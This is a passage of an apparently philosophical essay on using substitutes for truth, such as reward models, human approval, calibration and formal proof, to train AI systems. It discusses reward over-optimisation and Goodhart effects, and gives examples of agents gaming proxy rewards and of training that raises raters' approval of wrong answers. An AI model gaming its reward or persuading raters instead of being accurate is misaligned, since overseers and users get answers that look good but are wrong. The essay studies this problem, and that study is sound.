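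They also looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, and most of the results looked roughly normal. That is reassuring, but light tails are enough only if the errors are independent of quality, which they probably aren't. Suppose true scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers within 1 of the average, for which it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is zero on average at every level of quality. Yet the very highest proxy scores nearly all belong to mediocre answers, and the expected true score levels off near 1 however strictly we select. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but this does not fit their numbers.)

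### Training against a reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large "gold" model.

They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score for the best of n answers was close to

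R = d(α − βd),

where α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β how fast the improvement disappears. R is highest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if quality peaked with the best of 19 answers, the best of about 8,100 would be no better than an answer picked at random. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then also reward answers that are much too long.

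This experiment covers only the gap between the labels and the reward model. Gao and colleagues point out another gap, between the labels and what people really want, which their gold model could not show.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much more data would help. If labels compare M pairs of answers, they give information about at most 2M answers, so the most they can do is identify the best of those. The highest of many normal draws rises very slowly with their number, and the possible gain in true reward is therefore at most

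σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since there is little point in letting K grow beyond the logarithm of the amount of data.

To test this, they trained small reward models on M comparisons judged by a model with 70 billion parameters, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best gain they could reach grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), which rises by only about a quarter when M increases from 3,000 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests, but growth in proportion to M or √M did not fit. The pattern was much the same in another test where random noise changed a third of the labels, which supports the idea that a reward model can average out careless errors.

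Raychev and colleagues found that choosing the reward model that agrees best with the target above it is often a mistake. They compared judges that write out their reasoning before choosing a story with judges that choose immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but in seven of eight comparisons, the writing model reached a higher peak when it trained with a judge that chose immediately.

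With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 on a chess-style scale, then fell to 501. The other writer peaked at 961. The researchers had also trained the two judges differently. The gold judge rated the stories, so the ratings are not evidence of what human readers would prefer. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, a judge's error rate on a fixed set of examples was a poor guide to what happened once a writer was trained on its judgments.

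*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a more extreme example, which *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains with arrows. An agent can repeatedly travel to a goal, passing through an unpleasant stage just before it. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points, the stage is worth −1, and an average round trip takes 52 moves. The agent then earns 19 points per trip, or 0.37 per move. Now suppose the proxy gives 1 point for the unpleasant stage, because people are glad to see the agent get so close. Travelling earns 21 proxy points per trip, or 0.40 per move, but staying at the unpleasant stage earns 1 per move. The agent therefore stays there and loses 1 real point per move, which is the worst possible result.

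The true rewards for the three places are 0, −1 and 20, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 20. Their correlation is 0.996. As vectors, they point in almost the same direction, but the small angle between them changes which plan is best. Something similar happened when researchers trained an agent on people's choices between clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top of the ladder.

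*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on it. Proxy scores indeed don't reveal that point, and Gao and Aouad's teams could find it only because they had a gold model. But Maier and colleagues also treat severe harm as the likely default, because they think the errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. How likely harm is depends on the particular errors, and a developer who keeps checking results against something better than the proxy may notice a decline without having predicted it.

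### "Recursive Goodhart's law"

All these results compare a proxy with something better. In a forum debate about "recursive Goodhart's law", some participants questioned whether something better always exists. To explain why optimising a proxy is bad, we have to say the outcome is worse by some standard. But any standard we write down is open to the same objection, so what we call the true goal is probably just a better proxy.

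One participant objected that a goal can be definite even if nobody can measure it. Someone who gives money to fight COVID-19 wants fewer people to catch the disease, not fewer *reported* cases. Others replied that the donor wants fewer cases only for the sake of something else, such as fewer deaths or a better society, and that tracing these reasons back eventually leads to a goal that isn't well defined. There may also be no coherent goal at all, as with a child who has one dollar in a sweet shop, wants everything, and will be unhappy with any choice.

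The objector is right for claims about Caesar. By the equivalence schema, the claim about Brutus is true as long as he did what it says, and his having done it is not a proxy for some further standard. The chain of substitutes therefore ends at truth itself, although people may be unable to reach it.

The doubts are more serious for the chain that starts with Reddit votes. There may be no fact about which of two stories is better, or the answer may depend on the reader. We can still measure the divergence between neighbouring links in the chain without settling this. The gold judge's choices differ from the votes on 21 per cent of the pairs. We can also take the votes as our reference and measure how far the smaller judge departs from them. But we can't call the votes themselves mistaken without a true target.

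### Checks and shorter chains

The most direct way to bound how much error has grown is to compare the bottom of the chain with a target much higher up, which requires no knowledge of the links in between. If four links each have 95 per cent agreement, agreement between the ends could be anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent. But if careful historians check 400 randomly chosen answers and agree with the reward model on 83 per cent of them, that estimate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

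CAST was a check of this kind, since it counted deaths instead of irregular heartbeats. Such a check works only if the people doing it don't share the errors they are looking for. The sample should also come from the answers the model gives after training, because a proxy that worked well for the original answers may fail for the new ones.

Collecting new labels during training helps. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd × log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains.

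Another remedy is to shorten the chain. Two links with correlations of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62 between the ends, whereas four don't guarantee even a positive one. But the remaining links have to be good. A single link with a correlation of 0.5 would be worse than two links of 0.9, even in their worst case.

Some training methods adjust the language model directly to fit the raters' recorded choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also show the decline that Gao and colleagues found. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described the results of these methods, so over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model.

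## When a substitute is better understood than truth

People who recommend a substitute for truth usually claim to understand it better than truth. They may mean that it is *clearer*, so they have a better grasp of what it is, or that it is *easier to check*, so they can more often tell whether they have met it. A target can have one of these advantages without the other. We understand clearly what it takes for the claim that Brutus killed Caesar to be true, but nobody can check it. A developer can read a reward model's exact score without knowing which features of the answer produced it.

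If Davidson is right that truth is too basic to define, replacing it with justification or agreement won't make it clearer, since both involve belief, which he thinks is just as basic. This objection applies only to proposals that promise clarity. It doesn't affect most proposals, including Rorty's case for justification and companies' use of ratings, because their real attraction is that the substitute is easier to check. Putnam is a partial exception, since he objected that metaphysical realism was unclear. Yet his ideal conditions turned out to be much harder to explain than "There is a chair in my study".

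### Four tests

Anyone considering a substitute can ask four questions about it:

1. *Specification*: can people say what it is without using the notion of truth?
2. *Checking*: can they find out, at a cost they can estimate, whether they have met it?
3. *Match*: has anyone measured how well it agrees with truth on claims whose truth is known?
4. *Pressure*: does the agreement last when people optimise for the substitute?

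A substitute whose definition relies on truth is no clearer than truth, and it may be no easier to check. For example, if a judge's conditions count as good only when they include whatever it takes to be right, a person has to know the answer to recognise them. But some substitutes of this kind are easy to check. The definition of calibration mentions truth, and forecasters can still check their calibration by comparing the chances of rain they gave with how often it rained.

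A substitute for truth that people can't check only extends the regress. Replacing truth also involves a tradeoff, so people need to estimate how much effort the substitute takes. Epoch AI, for instance, knows roughly how long it takes to solve a FrontierMath problem again, so it can decide how many answers to recheck. A substitute that doesn't meet these requirements may still be an inspiring ideal, but it lacks the main reason to prefer it to truth.

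A substitute for truth can be easy to check and defined without mentioning truth, yet still be useless. Having an even number of letters meets both conditions, but checking sentences for it won't help anyone find out who killed Caesar. To exclude such targets, somebody has to compare the substitute with truth. Without that comparison, the substitute may be excellent, but its users don't know how much truth they are giving up.

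A substitute that matches the truth well may stop doing so once people aim at it. Prentice's condition for medical trials guards against one form of this problem, and psychologists have another way to check for it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) reports a distinction drawn by Gulliksen. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test and also improves their thinking at school, that counts in favour of the test. If it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intelligence. When a substitute fails because people aim at it, earlier measurements of how well it matched the truth no longer apply to the answers they are getting, but they can still use it to compare answers that nobody has tuned to it.

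### The six substitutes compared

| Substitute | Specification | Checking | Match | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified belief | Partly | Yes, for a particular audience | Seldom measured | Doubtful |
| Ideal agreement | Only by an incomplete list | No | Nobody can measure it | Nobody can test it |
| Coherence | Yes | Yes | Measured, with mixed results | Fails |
| Calibration | No | Yes, once the outcomes are in | Part of the definition | Passes if the reward also covers accuracy |
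| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Hardly measured for translations | Passes for the formal statement only |
| Human approval | Yes | Yes | Measured on some tasks | Fails |

Justified belief can be only partly specified without mentioning truth. Wikipedia can require a citation without mentioning truth, but it can't explain which sources are reliable without doing so. A list of ideal conditions may always leave out some source of error. Coherence can be specified without mentioning truth, because a logician can rely on listed rules of derivation and an engineer on the probabilities a model assigns.

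*Nature*'s comparison of two encyclopedias is a rare attempt to measure how accurate people are when they follow a rule about justification, and it covered only science. Nobody has ever obtained an ideal inquirer's verdict, so we can't compare one with the truth. Measuring calibration already involves comparing probabilities with what is true, but forecaster A showed that perfect calibration can be of little use. Mathematicians trust the axioms used in formal proofs without needing statistics, but they don't have a current error rate for translations into formal language.

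Justified belief is a doubtful substitute for truth under optimization pressure, because anyone who has to satisfy an audience may learn to persuade it instead of justifying the belief. Human approval fails under that pressure, as an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed. Coherence also fails when a model trains for too long on its own majority answers. Calibration holds up only if correct answers are also rewarded. A sound proof checker will reject invalid proofs however hard a model searches, but it can't detect a formal statement that misrepresents the original claim.

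Most of these substitutes are easy to check, and nearly all of them cause problems when people optimise for them. They differ most in where the chain of proxies ends. A reward model's score is as easy to read as a proof checker's verdict, but someone who knows the score still has to ask whether the raters would agree, and then whether they would be right. The proof checker's verdict needs no further proxy. Calibration on rain forecasts doesn't need one either, because someone can observe whether it rained, but when an answer key determines which answers count as correct, the chain continues to whoever wrote the key. Coherence also needs no further proxy, since a program can compute it, but a coherent set of answers may be entirely false.

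### Claims whose truth nobody knows

The most serious objection to this procedure is that measuring how well a substitute matches the truth requires claims whose truth somebody already knows, and nobody needs a substitute for those. People want one for the remaining claims, where the match may be worse. Those claims tend to remain unsettled because the evidence is poor or the problem is hard, and both make mistakes more likely.

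Suppose a rater judges 1,000 answers, and experts can settle 700 of them. She judges 95 per cent of those 700 correctly. Her accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 66.5 to 96.5 per cent, depending on how she does with the other 300. Checking more of the settled answers makes the 95 per cent figure more precise but hardly narrows that range.

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s. To validate an anxiety test, they would compare its scores with a criterion, such as a psychiatrist's ratings. But the ratings might be no better than the test, and checking them would require another criterion. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" to describe trying to relate every criterion to a more ultimate one.

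Cronbach and Meehl proposed to stop looking for a perfect criterion. Anxiety is a *construct*, an attribute that nobody observes directly but that shows in how people behave. A theory connects it with other attributes and with things people can observe, and the researcher tests what the theory predicts. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, 0.45 with their friends' ratings of how tense they are, and 0.55 with how badly they think after painful electric shocks. The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, so the test is unlikely to be measuring academic ambition instead. None of these comparisons is decisive, but together they make a good case that the test measures anxiety. If that case holds up, the test has *construct validity*.

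A measure can become better than the criterion first used to justify it. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. They then found that observers agreed about the readings, that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually that a theory of moving particles explained why. Now, if a room feels cold to someone but a good thermometer reads 25 degrees, we blame the person's senses. Because the theory also covers the sun, physicists can talk about its temperature even though they can't measure it the way they measure a room's.

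The sun's temperature is the best answer to the objection, since nobody could check a solar thermometer by touch. But the example works only because physicists know why thermometers track temperature. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a reward model's scores track truth. The little that researchers do know, such as that hurried raters like confident arguments, is mostly about how the scores fail to track it.

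A weaker form of the reply needs no deep theory. In the 1950s, an interest test by the psychologist Edward Strong had separate scales for different occupations. College students who scored high on the engineering scale were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. Cronbach and Meehl think this alone gives little reason to trust the scale for art, because interest in engineering may settle earlier than interest in art. But if thirty scales had all passed, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first. Similarly, a judge that does well in thirty varied fields deserves some trust in another. But all thirty fields would consist of questions with known answers, and the new one might not. Strong's method helps more here, because he recorded his predictions and waited. A developer can record a model's verdicts on open conjectures or next year's election and compare them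 with the answers once they are known.

Construct validation can also expose a fault when no correct answers are available. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If its scores have a correlation of 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, at least 16 per cent of their reliable variation (0.40²) has nothing to do with creativity. Similarly, suppose a reward model's scores for answers to a set of unsolved questions have a correlation of 0.5 with the answers' length, and length is unrelated to truth. Then the correlation between scores and truth can't exceed √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. This calculation depends on the developer being right that length is unrelated to truth.

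The standard is also harsh. Cronbach and Meehl say that one sound result against a theory can overturn all of it, and that any theory rebuilt from what is left must face new tests. The finding that training raised raters' approval of wrong answers looks like such a result for human approval. Psychologists themselves have not always met the standard. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) complains that it is still unclear which criteria a measure must meet.

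### From easy questions to hard ones

Another response is to simulate the problem using questions with known answers. Researchers train a model only on the easy questions, as if nobody could grade the hard ones, and then test it on the hard ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that training on easy questions often recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the benefit of training on hard ones. For example, if a model scores 50 per cent on hard questions without any labels and 70 per cent after training on hard questions, training on easy ones would bring it to between 64 and 70 per cent. They also found that the benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is large enough, and they could not rule out that the models had memorised some of the hard answers.

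For a substitute, it matters more whether a *judge* trained on easy problems also works on harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used maths problems with five levels of difficulty, treating the top two as hard, and compared models that write solutions with models that evaluate them. According to a later summary in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), reward models trained on easy problems could generalise to harder ones, while models that write solutions did not necessarily do so.

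Other results are worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained on easy chess puzzles did poorly on hard ones. In a larger test, Kordi and colleagues used the results of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of every question in six public test sets. The estimates relate a model's chance of answering correctly to the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty, using the same formula that predicts a rater's preference from the gap between two reward scores. They then divided each set into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time.

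Training helped most on groups of questions about as hard as the training questions. As the gap widened, the benefit shrank, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are mostly not the ones that are hard for models. Earlier studies that relied on human ratings may therefore have tested a smaller jump in difficulty than they appeared to.

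The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce stored answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on small problems also improved on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. A problem's size here is the size of the graph that represents it. Reinforcement learning worked best. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

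Somebody already knows the answer to each of these hard questions, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. The studies are most useful for showing how a judge's agreement with experts changes as questions get harder. If a judge agrees with experts on 95 per cent of easy answers, 94 per cent of moderate ones and 93 per cent of hard ones, it is reasonable to trust it on questions somewhat harder than the experts can answer, but not if the figures are 95, 85 and 65. This extrapolation can fail, as can any prediction about a new case.

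The rehearsal also covers only questions that are open because they are hard, such as Goldbach's conjecture, which a cleverer mathematician might settle. The question about Brutus is open because of lost evidence, which no amount of skill can recover. A better rehearsal for historians would be to take a well-documented murder, hide all but three of the sources, and see how often they still name the right killer.

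### Giving up the search for a substitute

Some philosophers doubt that looking for a better substitute is the right project. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising a simplified measure, or proxy, does harm. He uses a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that describes the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. The proxy depends only on the features people can measure, although the true value depends on all of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another.

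Maximising the proxy drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest level. If an unmeasured feature were still above its minimum, people could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a measured feature, and so raise the proxy further.

Maximising a proxy isn't always a disaster. In Neth's example, the features are happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The true value is x + y, but people maximise only x and end up with x = 4.25 and y = 0. Their total of 4.25 is worse than the 6 they had if they began with 3 of each, but slightly better than the 4 they had if they began with 2 of each. Neth therefore adds the condition that some unmeasured feature is now above its minimum, and that any attainable world in which it sinks to that minimum is worse than the present one. When this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off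 than doing nothing.

Neth finds the condition plausible for most things people care about, and it could hold for answers to questions. If raters noticed only fluency, and getting facts right took effort, a writer who maximised ratings would eventually put no effort into accuracy. Real raters catch some errors, so their ratings partly measure accuracy. The result also doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

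Two possible remedies are to keep changing the proxy and to stop optimising it when things get worse. But people can't choose the next proxy well without measuring the features they had been unable to measure, and they can't stop in time without knowing whether the true value is falling. Neth still allows proxies if people don't optimise them too hard, but he objects to treating any fixed measure as the thing to maximise. That fits Olsson's advice to keep truth as the higher goal, since someone who has forgotten about truth has no reason to stop.

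Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, leaves truth undefined and asks how an error could be detected. Take the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce it with a calibrated instrument, and a language model may produce it because such numbers are common in similar reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases. But if the laboratory's figure is wrong, recalibration or a repeat measurement can reveal the mistake, whereas nothing about the sample affects what the model writes.

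Reynolds examines the whole arrangement around a model, including any documents, instruments and reviewers. It can correct a new error only if five conditions hold together:

- information about the subject reaches the arrangement;
- the arrangement can register a discrepancy;
- the check doesn't merely repeat the original mistake;
- the discrepancy is specific enough to guide a response;
- the response can improve the output in time.

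If a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted but the staff ignore every alert, the readings stay wrong even though only the last condition fails.

Much of what a model gets right comes from corrections people made before or during its training. A model that learned arithmetic from an automatic checker will usually add correctly, but it can't check today's sales figure without some connection to today's sales. Asking it the same question many times doesn't provide that connection. A proof checker makes it possible to correct mathematical mistakes without observing the world.

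This approach has an advantage when the truth is unknown, because people can often tell whether an error *could* be discovered without knowing whether there is one. An error about Brutus could hardly be discovered unless somebody finds a new source. But the approach doesn't estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Reynolds also declines to combine the five conditions into a score, so it may be impossible to rank two arrangements with different weaknesses.

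Reynolds makes predictions that could fail. Giving a medical system access to guidelines should help with questions about standard recommendations, and much less with questions that depend on measuring a particular patient. If it helped equally with both, that would count against the theory. A simpler theory, that systems do better when they have relevant information, predicts the same pattern, so Reynolds proposes a harder test with new combinations of tools and tasks. So far, there are only simulations to check that the analysis would work.

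This account still relies on truth for measurement. To find out whether a checker is independent of the model it checks, Reynolds would count how often the checker repeats the model's mistakes, which requires knowing which answers were mistakes.
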